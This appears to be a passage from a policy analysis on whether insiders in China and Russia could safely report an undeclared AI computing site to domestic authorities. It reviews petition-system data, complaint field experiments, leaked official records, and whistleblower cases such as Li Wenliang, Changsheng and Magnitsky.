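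Central leaders presumably wanted grievances solved locally, and they chose a measure that was easy to collect. A treaty body that treated a low number of insider reports as a sign of good behaviour would give its members the same incentive.

The 2005 regulations expressly banned retaliation but left this incentive in place. After they took effect, petitioners told Human Rights Watch that the retrievers had moved from the gates of the petition offices to across the street. During the organisation's research trip, police rounded up more than 300 people outside the Party's discipline commission, sorted them by province and held them for 24 hours. People reporting to the discipline bodies in person could therefore run into the same trouble as those who went to a petition office. Human Rights Watch knew of no one who had been successfully prosecuted for attacking petitioners. A later report by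 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which Minzner discusses, suggested that the system's core problems remained.

The 2022 regulations require party committees and governments to assess petition work every year by whether officials solve problems promptly, lawfully and locally. That is a better standard than counting the petitioners who travel to Beijing. But assessors still have to find out whether a problem has been solved, and the easiest sign to check is whether the petitioner has stopped complaining.

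Prosecutors have gone further in dropping rankings. According to its draft report, the Supreme People's Procuratorate stopped ranking local procuratorates by their case data in October 2024 and scrapped a set of performance indicators. Yet the same report lists as achievements a 2.5 per cent fall in repeat petitions in 2025 and a 15.7 per cent fall in group visits. In August 2026 Zhejiang Daily reported that petition work in Zhejiang, a wealthy coastal province, showed a favourable trend of "five declines". Officials may have brought about these declines by solving problems, but lower numbers are still presented as good news.

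Officials also still seem to intercept petitioners. On 12 August 2026 Li Wenzhang, then head of the national petition bureau, wrote in a Party newspaper that officials must firmly correct the practice of blocking people from petitioning normally. Lianhe Zaobao, which summarised the article, also quoted his demand for a severe crackdown on petitioners who cause disturbances. A bureau chief would have little reason to condemn a practice that had ended years earlier. Caixin's *人事观察｜国家信访局局长调整 59岁赵世堂接棒63岁李文章* (2026) reported that Zhao Shitang replaced Li in November, so it is too early to tell whether the bureau will act on what Li wrote.

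The law has made interception easier to justify. Under rules in force since 1 July 2026, people must in principle raise grievances where they live. According to Lianhe Zaobao, they may not travel to another province to petition the national bureau or a central ministry without written documents from the responsible department. The rules also require local departments to accept complaints and resolve them locally where they can, which should help people whose local office is merely lazy. But if the city is protecting the fourth site, the engineer would need documents from the same local authorities she wants to complain about in Beijing. A retriever who stops her without those documents can now claim to be enforcing the rules.

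She can avoid much of this by posting a letter, although that does not protect her from the risks of photocopying. The restriction applies to people who travel, and retrievers cannot identify her by her accent if she writes. Some of the violence in Yu's figures occurred because people had to appear in person, which is another reason not to apply those figures directly to her.

### The 70 per cent claim and the missing survey

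People discussing Chinese whistleblowers also sometimes claim that about 70 per cent of those who reported crimes suffered retaliation. They attribute the figure to the Supreme People's Procuratorate, but its origin is unconfirmed, and it seems to circulate without a year, a sample or a definition of retaliation. The procuratorate's draft report on 2025 gives no retaliation rate.

The definition of retaliation alone could change the result a great deal, because many more people would report a demotion or a refused permit, which the 2016 rules count as retaliation, than would report a beating. It matters just as much who was counted. A rate of 70 per cent would be extraordinary among everyone who ever contacted a prosecutor, but unsurprising, and perhaps low, among those who came back to ask for protection. Until somebody produces the original count, the engineer should not use the 70 per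 cent figure as her estimate of the risk.

That estimate would require a survey of everyone who reported in a given year, including people who gave up after one letter. The survey would have to separate signed from unsigned reports, and complaints about officials from complaints about employers, and follow people long enough to see who lost a job. Chinese discipline offices could already draw such a sample, since they register every report. But they would be poorly placed to conduct the interviews, because someone who has suffered for reporting is unlikely to say so to the office that leaked her name.

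No survey appears to have asked insiders at technology companies in China or Russia whether they have reported wrongdoing to the authorities and what happened next. Official records do mention such insiders, but for reasons other than reporting wrongdoing. For example, the procuratorate's report includes the case of a former engineer at a semiconductor company who described its production process in interviews with consultants, knowing that the clients included foreign organisations. In May 2025 a court sent him to prison for illegally providing trade secrets to foreigners.

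## Field experiments and leaked records

Researchers can better judge how officials respond to different complaints by sending letters themselves and varying them at random, as two teams have done in China on a large scale. A survey of complainants can't show what officials would have done with a different letter, because people choose where and how to complain. Leaks have also revealed what a Chinese propaganda office told its superiors and what thousands of Russians wrote to an office that was supposed to keep their letters confidential. None of this evidence concerns AI, but some of it measures what the official statistics leave out.

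### What makes a local office answer

*Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) tested how often Chinese county governments answer a request for help. Most counties run an online forum where citizens can write to officials, and the researchers managed to post on 2,103 of them. In each post, an invented man wrote that he and his wife had lost their jobs, that he had a sick mother and a son at school to support, and that his residential committee had told him he did not qualify for *dibao*, a cash benefit for poor households. He asked the county to help him get it.

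About a quarter of the counties received only this text, and the others received it with one of three additions. In the first, the man wrote that people around him had the same problem and that they would try to work out what to do together. In the second, he wrote that he would have to report the matter to higher officials. In the third, he wrote that he was a loyal, long-standing Party member. The researchers assigned the versions at random among the counties in each prefecture, the level of government above the county, so differences in the reply rate should come from the wording.

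The basic request got a reply from 32 per cent of counties. The hint of collective action raised this by 10 percentage points and the threat to tell superiors by 8, a difference too small to show that one works better than the other. Party membership added 4 points, which could be chance. When the engineer writes to her city, saying that she will go to the province next would probably improve her chance of an answer more than stressing her loyalty would. But if the city is protecting the fourth site, it would also warn the city to act against her quickly.

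The threat to tell superiors produced 49 more replies than the basic request did, but 17 of them were what Chen and colleagues call deferrals, which gave no information about how to obtain the benefit. In many deferrals, officials said that a personal detail, such as an address, was missing. An unemployed man can supply his address without much worry, but an engineer who has left hers out on purpose has to decide whether the official wants it in order to help her or to track her down.

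The two threats also differed in how often they drew public replies. In the control group, 66 per cent of replies were visible to any forum visitor. The figure rose to 76 per cent after the hint of collective action but was little changed, at 64 per cent, after the threat to tell superiors. Chen and colleagues suggest that an official who fears his superiors wants to solve the problem without spreading the bad news. That would suit the engineer, who doesn't want publicity either, as long as the official solves the problem by closing the site.

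A reply rate of 32 per cent is far higher than the success rate in the 2004 petitioner survey, in which three of about 2,000 people succeeded. A reply is much easier to get than a solution. But Chen and colleagues also cite a 2013 survey in 29 provincial capitals, in which 54.8 per cent of residents who had made complaints or suggestions to local government said they had received help. These were ordinary residents, most of whom presumably never took a complaint to Beijing. The 2013 figure is therefore a better guide to how a first letter usually fares, although it too covers mostly harmless subjects.

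The experiment could not measure retaliation, because there was nobody to retaliate against. About 60 per cent of the forums required a phone number and 10 per cent a personal identification number, and the researchers filled in random digits. The request was also easy to answer, because officials get many questions about *dibao* and a clerk could reply in a few lines without offending anybody important. A clerk who received a letter about an undeclared cluster would have to find out what a cluster is and perhaps ask the mayor about it. The baseline of 32 per cent is therefore probably too optimistic for the engineer. The finding that local officials dislike complaints to their superiors seems more likely to apply to the engineer's case, since it depends on how officials advance their careers and not on the subject of the letter.

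### Complaining in private and in public

An answer to a complaint is of little use to a treaty if the company continues the violation. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) compares what companies did after confidential complaints with what they did after public ones. It is the closest existing test of whether a domestic reporting channel can work without publicity.

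The Chinese government requires large polluters to install instruments that record their emissions every hour, and it publishes the readings. In 2020 the requirement covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. More than a third of the monitored firms broke a limit at least once in 2019, although regulators could see the readings.

The researchers divided the firms at random into three groups and checked the data daily for violations for eight months. When a firm in the first group (a seventh of the total) broke a limit, the researchers did nothing. For firms in the second group (five-sevenths), a volunteer complained privately, by sending a direct message to the local environmental bureau, using the ministry's complaints website or hotline, or phoning the firm. For the remaining seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a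 Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau. The private and public complaints had almost the same wording. In all, the volunteers complained about nearly 3,000 violations.

Public posts cut later violations by more than 60 per cent compared with firms that nobody complained about. On average, they also lowered sulphur dioxide concentrations by 12.2 per cent and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7 per cent. Private complaints brought only modest improvements. The firms that had broken the limits most often before the experiment accounted for most of the reductions.

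The researchers then tested whether visibility explained the difference. They paid a social media firm to add likes and shares to half of the public posts, which raised the average from less than one to about ten. Regulators became 40 per cent more likely to reply to these posts and nearly 65 per cent more likely to investigate on site, and their replies were twice as long. Ten is a small number, but regulators had told the researchers that preventing unrest over pollution was one of their main aims, and that several bureau directors had lost their jobs over such unrest. In the journal version of the study, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) concluded that public complaints seem to shift regulators' attention from helping the economy grow to avoiding unrest.

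This is discouraging for the engineer, who can't use the method that worked. A Weibo post about the fourth site might disclose trade secrets or state secrets, and her managers would soon have a short list of possible authors. The post also might not have the same effect, because a hidden data centre is much less likely than a polluting factory to cause unrest.

A private report could do better in her case because it might tell officials something new. The volunteers' readings were already on a government website, so their private messages were only reminders, while her letter would reveal a building that the ministry may never have heard of. A regulator who has proof of a violation and still waits for a public complaint lacks the will to act, so new information won't help. A city that supplied land and electricity to the hidden site is in much the same position, but a ministry that the company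 has deceived may lack the facts. The experiment should therefore worry her a good deal if she plans to write to the city, but much less if she plans to write to the ministry.

Compliance was also unusually cheap. The researchers went along on inspections and found that almost all the large polluters already owned the equipment they needed and had switched it off to save money. A firm only had to turn it back on to satisfy the bureau. A company that stops a training run halfway loses months of work, so it would resist harder. Under Chinese environmental law, a bureau can impose a large fine only if inspectors confirm a violation on site, issue a warning, and find a second violation on another visit in the following month. A treaty whose domestic enforcement copied this procedure would give the company about a month's notice, which might be enough time to finish the run.

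The volunteers took little personal risk. Bureaus sometimes telephone a firm for information after a complaint, but the volunteers were outsiders who quoted published data, so such a call gave the plant's managers no reason to suspect their own staff. A similar call about the engineer's letter could expose her.

The researchers also tested whether complaints led regulators to neglect other firms, by subjecting 95 per cent of the monitored firms to complaints in some cities and 70 per cent in others. They found no sign that firms nobody complained about polluted more where complaints were more common. Sulphur dioxide in the air was 3.5 per cent lower in the cities with more complaints, although the statistical evidence for that is weak. If offices that check data centres behaved similarly, they could follow up reports without neglecting their other work. That may be too hopeful for AI, because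 far more people can test a chimney's emissions than can tell what a cluster is being used to train.

### What a prefecture kept from its province

In both experiments, the researchers could see how officials treated the person who complained but not what the officials told their superiors. In December 2014, somebody leaked the emails of the propaganda department of a prefecture in south central China that Pan and Chen (2018) call J. Prefecture. In *Concealing Corruption*, they used the emails to compare the complaints the department had noticed with those it passed to the province.

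Part of a propaganda department's job is to watch what citizens complain about online and report it to the next level up. It doesn't investigate the complaints or punish anyone. The J. department regularly summarized posts that had angered people, sending some summaries to the province and keeping others in the prefecture. Between January and November 2014, these summaries contained 1,412 different complaints, of which 590 reached the province.

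| Subject of the complaint | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| Everything else | 1,011 | 434 | 43% |

The last row was calculated by subtraction, which assumes that no complaint belongs in two of the rows above it. In their text, Pan and Chen give 31 per cent for the first row, but their counts work out to 22 per cent. They treated a county as having ties if at least two of the prefecture's 14 top Party leaders had been born or had worked there, which was true of six of the twelve counties.

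So the department mostly protected its own bosses, and to a lesser extent their friends. It told the province that a police chief in a county Pan and Chen call X. was accused of using torture to extract confessions, and that a former Party secretary there had allegedly sold reservoir land illegally. It did not pass on roughly equally serious accusations from another county, Y., where people accused the health insurance bureau of misusing their money and about ten city management officers of beating citizens.

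The pattern could have had innocent causes, since the department might have sent up only complaints that seemed important or reliable, or that the prefecture couldn't handle itself. After Pan and Chen adjusted for several such factors, complaints about the prefecture were still 21 percentage points less likely to reach the province. The result for counties with ties is less certain, because after the same adjustments it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

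The department could hide complaints from the province without lying, since everything it did report could be an accurate summary of a real complaint. An official who invents a growth figure risks exposure when somebody checks it, but one who leaves out a complaint can say he had to be selective. The prefecture didn't have to delete much either. About 84 per cent of the complaints were on websites it had no power to censor, where provincial officials could have read them. Pan and Chen infer that the province wasn't looking. By the end of 2016 the national anti-corruption campaign had not caught any of the prefecture's leaders, and the prefecture's Party secretary had been promoted to the province's leadership. That doesn't prove the accusations were true, but nobody seems to have been eager to check them.

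This fits the collusion account well. The head of the propaganda department depended on the prefecture's leaders for promotion, not on the provincial department that relied on his reports. It also helps explain why counties in the first experiment responded to the threat to tell superiors. Local officials can often decide what their superiors hear, but they lose that control when a citizen writes to the province directly.

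One prefecture can't represent all of China, and the emails don't cover meetings and phone calls in which the province may have learned more. Pan and Chen can't be certain that the archive is genuine, although they think it is too large and complicated to be a forgery. To check whether J. was unusual, they sampled 54 prefectures at random. In 45 of them, the leaders had about as much reason to seek promotion, relative to their provincial superiors, as those in J. Concealment of this kind could therefore be common, but nobody has measured it elsewhere.

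The 22 per cent figure matters most for the engineer, because her letter accuses a city of helping to hide a site. In one way, her letter would be easier to suppress than the J. Prefecture complaints, which were already public, because it would exist only in the office that opened it. But she could bypass the city by writing to the provincial discipline commission, a route the leaked emails do not cover.

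Nobody has measured how often domestic offices forward reports to a treaty body, and these figures are about the closest evidence available. Suppose the city passes 22 per cent of such reports to the province, and the province passes half of those to Beijing. The central government would then see about 11 per cent. Even if it forwarded all of them in good faith, it could still be a poor source for the treaty body. The overall forwarding rate would be close to the 10 per cent at which, in the earlier example, the treaty body could learn almost nothing from receiving no reports.

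### The Russian ombudsman's exposed complaints

Russia has no comparable experiment, but in 2025 the office of its human rights ombudsman, Tatyana Moskalkova, accidentally exposed online thousands of complaints that people had sent in confidence. Moskalkova takes appeals from citizens and reports to President Putin. Echo, a Russian news outlet in Berlin, collected the files and gave them to The New York Times, which reported the leak in *How Thousands of Secret Russian Documents Were Exposed* (Troianovski and Sonne, 2025).

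Echo counted 9,476 complaints filed between late April and early September 2025, according to Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that follows the Russian military. More than 70 per cent concerned the war in Ukraine. Times journalists analysed over 6,000 complaints from soldiers and people close to them, according to the newspaper's video *How We Tracked Abuses in the Russian Army (2025)*.

According to the Times investigation, which Low (2026) reproduces on his blog, soldiers who complain, object to hopeless missions or refuse to pay bribes face beatings, confinement in basements or pits, or hours tied to a tree. Recruits said they were pressured to sign longer contracts and threatened with transfer to an assault unit if they refused. These are allegations, and people with nothing to complain about don't write to an ombudsman, so the files can't show how common such treatment is. But thousands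 of people in a dangerous position still thought it was worth writing to a state office.

The office had encouraged them to think so. In June 2025, while these complaints were arriving, Moskalkova presented her annual report to Putin. The Kremlin's summary of the *Meeting with Human Rights Commissioner Tatyana Moskalkova* (2025) said her staff paid particular attention to helping participants in the war and their families.

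There appears to be no public account of what happened afterwards to the people whose complaints were exposed, and Moskalkova's office did not respond to the Times's request for comment. Such an account would be hard to produce. If a commander sends a man to an assault unit a month after his wife's letter appears online, the commander may have read the letter, or he may have been short of men. The exposure put a large number of people at risk of retaliation, but it can't be used to estimate how often retaliation occurred.

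The collusion account concerns officials who have something to gain from revealing a name, but as far as anyone knows, nobody gained anything in this case. Even if an office keeps its confidentiality promises and employs only honest people, one wrong website setting can expose everyone who has written to it. A database holding several months of complaints can expose all the complainants at once, whereas the clerk near Beijing who allegedly photocopied the farmers' letter could betray only the people who had signed it. Russia's rules now push people who write electronically towards systems that confirm their identity.

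Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a state secret. Reports about welfare payments and factory chimneys embarrass local officials at most, whereas these letters described how an army treats its own soldiers during a war. But the letter writers faced a different choice from the engineer's. Many of them feared that they or somebody they loved would be killed if they kept quiet. Under the earlier test, they valued a successful report so highly that even a small chance of success could justify a serious risk. The engineer is safe as long as she says nothing, so the same risk could easily silence her.

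Another set of complaints suggests what may happen when the state does not want them investigated. International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that monitors democracy, relayed a report by the Russian outlet Verstka that military prosecutors had received almost 12,000 formal complaints since the war began about "zeroing out", military slang for commanders getting their own men killed. Verstka's sources inside the prosecutors' office said there was an unstated ban on investigating these complaints until the war is over. Another outlet, Vot Tak, confirmed more than half of Verstka's findings, though not necessarily the ban, which rests on the word of anonymous officials. If they are right, an office can keep accepting and counting complaints long after it has stopped acting on them. An engineer who reported a state-directed training run to such an office might get a registration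 number and a polite letter, and have no way to tell that the investigation had never begun.

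## Insiders who reported at home

The invented father in the county experiment had no job to lose, and the leaked Russian letters do not show what happened after they were sent. Finding out what happens to people who report, and to the problems they report, requires following individual cases. Four cases, two from each country, show at least part of this.

### Two doctors in Wuhan

On 27 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, who ran the respiratory department of a hospital in Wuhan, told the hospital about three patients with pneumonia she couldn't explain. The hospital informed the district's disease control centre, and the city's centre arranged interviews and tests the same day. Two days later the hospital reported four more cases, all connected with the Huanan seafood market. The city health commission sent experts and had the patients moved to another hospital that evening. This account comes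 from the National Supervisory Commission's later investigation, published by Xinhua (2020).

Zhang's information reached the city within a day, while a petition office has 15 days just to forward a letter. But her report accused nobody. Reporting strange illnesses is part of a doctor's job, and the hospital had no reason to hide the illnesses, because it hadn't caused them. Her case shows how quickly an internal channel can work when nobody handling the report has anything to lose, but the engineer's letter would have to go through people who do.

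Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, warned former classmates on WeChat instead of using an official channel. At about 17:30 on 30 December, a colleague sent him material about the new patients. Thirteen minutes later he told the classmates' group chat that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS from the market, and added a laboratory result and an 11-second video of a lung scan. An hour after that he wrote that tests had confirmed a coronavirus, and asked the group to warn their families but not to spread the news. His screen name included his real name, city and department. Screenshots of the messages soon spread widely online.

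Hospital managers questioned Li the next morning and had him write a statement about what he had done. At 13:38 that day, the city health commission announced 27 cases of viral pneumonia and said it had found no clear sign that the disease passed between people. The police relied partly on this announcement when they investigated him, although it came about 20 hours after his first message.

On 3 January Li went to a police station and signed a letter of reprimand. In it he acknowledged that sharing the information had been "illegal", according to China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020). The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases* adds that the letter contained a threat of arrest. The officer who spoke to Li signed the letter twice, once for himself and once for a colleague who had not taken part.

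Li went back to work, fell ill on 10 January and died of the virus on 7 February. His death caused widespread public anger, and the National Supervisory Commission set up an inquiry the same day. On 19 March its investigators reported that the reprimand was improper and that the police had not followed correct procedure. They recommended that the local supervisory body get the police to withdraw the reprimand. Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020) reported that Wuhan's police did so within hours and apologised to his family. According to China Daily, the deputy head of the police station received an administrative punishment and the officer a warning.

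The engineer could take some comfort from this, since a central body overruled a local one and punished the people responsible. But the correction came 76 days after the reprimand, and only after Li had died and become famous. The commission also found that his hospital had not punished him or changed his shifts. That may well be true, but the investigators could not interview Li and had to rely on documents and other people's accounts. They also did not name the colleague who had sent him the material, or say whether anybody had questioned that person too.

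The central investigators credited Li's messages with making people take the outbreak more seriously, but they warned that "hostile forces" were presenting him as an opponent of the system when he was a Party member. China Media Project read this as the Party claiming him for itself. Hong Kong Free Press (2020) wrote that Beijing had sought to direct criticism at provincial officials and had sacked several of them, and The China Project's *CCP report on death of Dr. Li Wenliang scapegoats Wuhan police* made a similar point about the inquiry. This is consistent with central leaders using complaints to supervise their subordinates, and the same approach would help an engineer whose information embarrassed only city officials.

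Neither doctor was trying to inform anyone abroad, including the World Health Organization. Li only wanted to warn his friends. An engineer who mentions the fourth site to former classmates may also think the conversation is private, but if one of them takes a screenshot, she has no legal protection as a reporter, because she hasn't reported to any authority.

### The tip about Changsheng's vaccines

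The best candidate for a successful insider report is the case against Changsheng, a company in the north-eastern province of Jilin that was China's second-largest producer of rabies vaccine. It had left state control between 2003 and 2006, according to BusinessLIVE's *Chinese rabies vaccine maker accused of falsifying data; shares plunge 10%* (2018).

The drug authorities had already announced in November 2017 that two batches of the company's combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus did not meet the standard. They did not tell the public that these vaccines had already been distributed, according to OCCRP's *Chinese Company Sells Unsafe Vaccines, Arrests Made* (2018).

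In July 2018, inspectors on a surprise visit found that Changsheng had forged production and inspection records for its rabies vaccine. On 15 July, the regulator ordered the company to stop making the vaccine. Ten days later, *China vaccine scandal* (Murphy, 2018), an article in the medical journal BMJ, said that investigators had "reportedly acted on a tip-off from an ex-employee".

The case counts as a success for an insider only if the reported tip was real, which is at least plausible. Fierce Pharma's *Top Chinese rabies vaccine maker ordered to stop production over forged data* says the regulator had issued the company's manufacturing licence for this vaccine only three months earlier. Any checks it made then had therefore missed the forgery or come before it. Somebody who knew how the factory kept its records could have told inspectors where to look. But it remains unclear who the person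 was, what they told the regulator and what happened to them afterwards.

If there was a tip, it is encouraging that the regulator stopped production about a week before most of the public anger. Medical Xpress' *Viral post inflames public anger in China vaccine scandal* (2018) described how that anger came when an essay alleging corruption in the drug industry spread online. Unlike the volunteers in the pollution experiment, a former employee who reveals forged records tells the regulator something new.

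Most of the heavier consequences came after the essay. Police detained 15 people, including the chief executive, according to state media reports cited by Medical Xpress (2018). The Party's discipline commission and the securities regulator also opened investigations. In October the government fined the company $1.3 billion (Rabies Bulletin Europe, 2018). It is unclear how much of this would have happened without the publicity. The company had still obtained a new licence after the less publicised finding of November 2017.

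Of the four cases, this is the closest to the engineer's. A private company had given a central regulator false records, much like a false declaration of computing sites, and the regulator could shut down production immediately. But two differences make the engineer's position worse.

The person reported to be the source had already left, so the company could no longer use dismissal, the form of retaliation that Chinese law does least to restrain. It could still sue or warn other employers.

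The other is that the regulator knew where the factory was. Drug inspectors can turn up at a licensed plant without a tip, which gives a source the kind of cover that sources need in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. The press then removed some of that cover by reporting that a former employee had talked, which left the company with a much shorter list of suspects. At the engineer's undeclared site, the inspectors' arrival alone would tell the operators nearly as much as that press report told the company.

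A treaty body would also have learned of the Changsheng violation from the news. The regulator had good reason to publicise it, because a recall works only if clinics hear about it. A ministry that closed a hidden data centre would have no patients to warn, so it would have less reason to announce the closure.

### Sergei Magnitsky

Sergei Magnitsky was head of tax at Firestone Duncan, a Moscow firm whose clients included Russian companies owned by Hermitage, then the largest foreign investment fund in the country. He learned of a fraud through his work, but he worked for its victim, not the people he accused. The fullest account is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Magnitskiy and Others v. Russia* (2019).

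In June 2007, police investigating a client of the Hermitage fund seized documents and seals belonging to three of the fund's own companies, which were unrelated to the investigation. In October, the companies' lawyers discovered that a court had transferred the companies to a new owner without Hermitage's knowledge. The lawyers complained to the prosecutor general, his office's investigative committee and the interior ministry, accusing two police officers in particular of using the seized papers to carry out the fraud.

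On 11 December the prosecutor general's office declined to investigate and forwarded part of the complaint to St Petersburg, where prosecutors later decided there had been no crime. On 26 December the Russian treasury paid the three stolen companies a tax refund of 5.4 billion roubles, about $230 million. The lawyers didn't know about the refund yet, so they could not have warned of it. But an investigator who had taken the complaint seriously in those 15 days might have found the refund applications and stopped the payment.

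One office did respond when a special investigator opened a case on the theft of the companies in February 2008. On 5 June, Magnitsky told the investigator about the refund and the alleged role of the two officers. On 21 July, Hermitage filed another criminal complaint and made it public, and Magnitsky spoke to journalists about the case.

Two days later, a senior official at the interior ministry, where the two officers worked, merged an existing tax evasion case with three others. One of the cases concerned two companies that Magnitsky had allegedly advised. Police arrested Magnitsky on 24 November, five and a half months after his interview.

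The courts extended his detention five times. In the summer of 2009 prison doctors found gallstones and signs of pancreatitis, and a surgeon planned an operation. About two weeks later, the authorities moved him to a prison without the equipment to treat him. On 16 November a prison doctor decided to send him urgently to a surgical unit, but the ambulance waited more than two and a half hours for an escort. He died that evening. One official report recorded that a guard had used a rubber truncheon on him, but the guard later said that entry was a typing error.

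Nobody went to prison for Magnitsky's death. Investigators dropped the case against one doctor because the time limit for prosecution had passed, and a court acquitted another at the prosecutor's request. In March 2013 investigators closed the investigation into his death, saying it was implausible that anyone had prosecuted him in revenge. That July a Moscow court convicted him of tax evasion, more than three years after he died.

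In August 2019 the European Court ruled that Russia had failed to protect Magnitsky's life, that guards had ill-treated him and that the authorities had not properly investigated either matter. It also found that the courts had prolonged his detention without sufficient reason, that he had been held in overcrowded conditions for part of the time, and that trying a dead man was inherently unfair. It awarded his widow and mother 34,000 euros between them.

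But the court rejected the complaint about the arrest itself. His family argued that the police had arrested him to make him withdraw his accusations. The judges replied that the tax inquiry had begun in 2004, long before he accused anybody. They also said that witnesses and documents supported the suspicion, and that he had seemed to be preparing to leave the country. They accepted that the alleged conflict of interest could support the family's argument, but they did not find the bad faith or deception they required to call the arrest arbitrary.

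Russia's justice ministry then claimed that the court had found Magnitsky's whole detention to be in order, which VOA rated as misleading. That rating was too mild, because the same judgment condemned the length of the detention. Some of Magnitsky's supporters make the opposite mistake and treat the judgment as proof that his arrest was retaliation.

The judges decided that the police had grounds to arrest him, but not why the police acted on those grounds when they did. An inquiry opened for honest reasons in 2004 could still have been used against him in 2008. The timing makes that look fairly likely but doesn't prove it, and an international court with both sides' documents could not establish it ten years later.

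The engineer has probably broken a rule too. If she copied a network plan to support her report, the company can accuse her of stealing trade secrets, and the accusation may be correct. If it is, a treaty that protects insiders only from baseless charges would not protect her.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe said in 2014 that the authorities had sent the complaints to the same interior ministry officials accused in them. The court quoted this but made no finding of its own. Russia's law on appeals already prohibited offices from sending ordinary complaints to the officials accused in them, but reports of crime follow a separate procedure.

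### Alexei Dymovsky

Alexei Dymovsky, a police major in the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk, began with a personal grievance. He said his superiors had blocked him from claiming compensation for a work injury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Briefing*. He seems to have tried to settle only this claim inside the service, not the corruption he later described.

On 6 November 2009, Dymovskiy posted two videos addressed to Vladimir Putin, then prime minister. In them he accused police chiefs, particularly those in Novorossiysk, of numerous abuses, according to Caucasian Knot's *Investigation of Dymovskiy's criminal case stopped* (2010). In the passages translated in Global Voices' *Russia* (2009), he complained of staged crimes and of orders to imprison certain people. He also said he had become a major because he had promised his chief that he would jail an innocent person.

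After the appeal had drawn almost 200,000 views, the interior ministry promised an inquiry whose findings were to go to Putin, The World (2017) reported. The police dismissed Dymovsky almost at once, and a local prosecutor began to investigate him for libel. At a packed press conference in Moscow on 10 November, he complained of surveillance and of efforts to stop him from making the trip, according to International Business Times' *Russian ex-officer's anti-corruption blog causes stir*.

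In December investigators accused him of embezzling about 560 euros while he worked on drug cases, according to DW's *'YouTube' cop charged* (2009). A court ordered his arrest in January. The Moscow Times' *Arrest of YouTube Appeal Cop Scrutinized* reported that the officials who requested the arrest argued that he had threatened investigators and had no permanent job. The police had fired him two months earlier. He denied the threats, and his lawyer told The National, in *YouTube police accuser arrested for fraud*, that the authorities had been looking for an excuse since November.

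He spent six weeks in custody, according to JURIST's *Russia ex-police officer found guilty of slander for YouTube corruption video* (2010). In March 2010 a court ruled that he had defamed two heads of the Novorossiysk police. It ordered him to compensate them and publicly retract his statements, as KHPG's *Russian reality* (2010) reported. But that month the Investigative Committee told its regional branch to reconsider the arrest, and by 6 April the criminal case against him had ended.

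So the central authorities may have softened his treatment, though they did not prevent it. The findings of the ministry's inquiry are less clear. The defamation ruling left the accused police chiefs better off, since they could now point to a judgment in their favour.

Dymovsky was charged with embezzling 560 euros, although he had confessed on camera to promising to jail an innocent man, which is far more serious. Unlike the embezzlement charge, a prosecution for that promise would have required investigators to ask who had wanted it, and the answer would have led straight back to his superiors.

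The engineer is in a somewhat similar position, because she kept the network running at a site she now says is illegal. If she reports it, she also reports her own part in it. A state that wants insiders to come forward has to tell them beforehand that it won't use their own involvement against them.

### What the four cases have in common

The table puts the two Wuhan doctors on separate lines, because they used different routes.

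| Who reported | Whom the report accused | Where it went | What happened to the person | What happened to the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jixian | Nobody | Her hospital, then the district and city | No punishment on record in the inquiry | The city investigated the same day |
| Li Wenliang | Nobody | A private chat, which leaked | Reprimand, withdrawn after his death | More attention to the outbreak |
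| Former Changsheng employee | A company | The drug regulator, reportedly | Unknown | Production stopped, detentions and a large fine followed |
| Sergei Magnitsky | Officers of the interior ministry | A special investigator, then also the press | Arrest, death in custody | Investigators found no link between the police and the fraud |
| Alexei Dymovsky | The heads of a city's police | A public video to the prime minister | Dismissal, custody, defamation ruling | A ministry inquiry with an unclear result |

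Who is accused seems to matter a great deal. The company lost its case against the state, while the police officers were not convicted. None of the five insiders accused the central leadership, so the table can't show how the state treats someone who does. Dymovsky expressly asked Putin for help. Magnitsky came closest to accusing the leadership, since the officers he accused belonged to a central ministry, and he suffered most.

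Accusing police officers is also unusually dangerous, because they can open a case against their accuser. A mayor who helped hide a data centre would have to persuade someone else to open a case. The engineer's company would have to persuade the police, which might not be difficult in a city that depends on the company for jobs.

Outcomes also differed by how the insiders reported. Zhang and, apparently, the former employee told only an office, and neither is known to have been punished. The police acted against Li, Magnitsky and Dymovsky after what they had said became public. This pattern could be read as a reason for insiders to avoid the press.

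But the comparison is weaker than it looks. Both Russian cases involve police officers and publicity, and neither of the quiet reports came from Russia, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the country from the effects of who was accused and how the report was made. Magnitsky spoke to the investigator nearly seven weeks before the press campaign, and the ministry may have started preparing its case at any point in between. Publicity also sometimes helped. Without it, the supervisory commission probably would not have looked into a reprimand from a neighbourhood police station, and Dymovsky might have stayed in custody longer.

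### The cases nobody hears about

All of these people are known because their cases attracted attention. If Changsheng had quietly corrected its records after a warning, the former employee would have succeeded completely and no journalist would have written about it. The best result for a source is that the problem goes away and nobody learns there was a source. Chinese discipline offices also require people who report under their real names to keep the outcome confidential.

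Quiet punishments also go unrecorded. A technician whose company doesn't renew her contract may not know that her letter influenced the decision. If she suspects it did, she has little evidence to show a reporter, and talking to one could make things worse. Magnitsky's story survived because his client was a large foreign fund with lawyers, money and its own grievance. The death of an accountant at a provincial factory would probably have been recorded only in a prison register.

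The public record can be badly distorted when punishments are more likely than successes to become public. Suppose that in one country 200 reports a year succeed and 50 end in punishment. If the public hears of one in 100 successes and one in five punishments, it will know of two successes and ten punishments. People will conclude that reporting usually ends badly, even though success is four times as common as punishment.

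Suppose that a second country has 50 successes and 200 punishments, but its government publicizes the successes and hides the punishments. If the public hears of one success in five and one punishment in 100, it will know of ten successes and two punishments. The country that treats insiders worse will then have a much better reputation. In both examples, the ratio of known successes to known punishments depends more on which cases become public than on how many of each occur.

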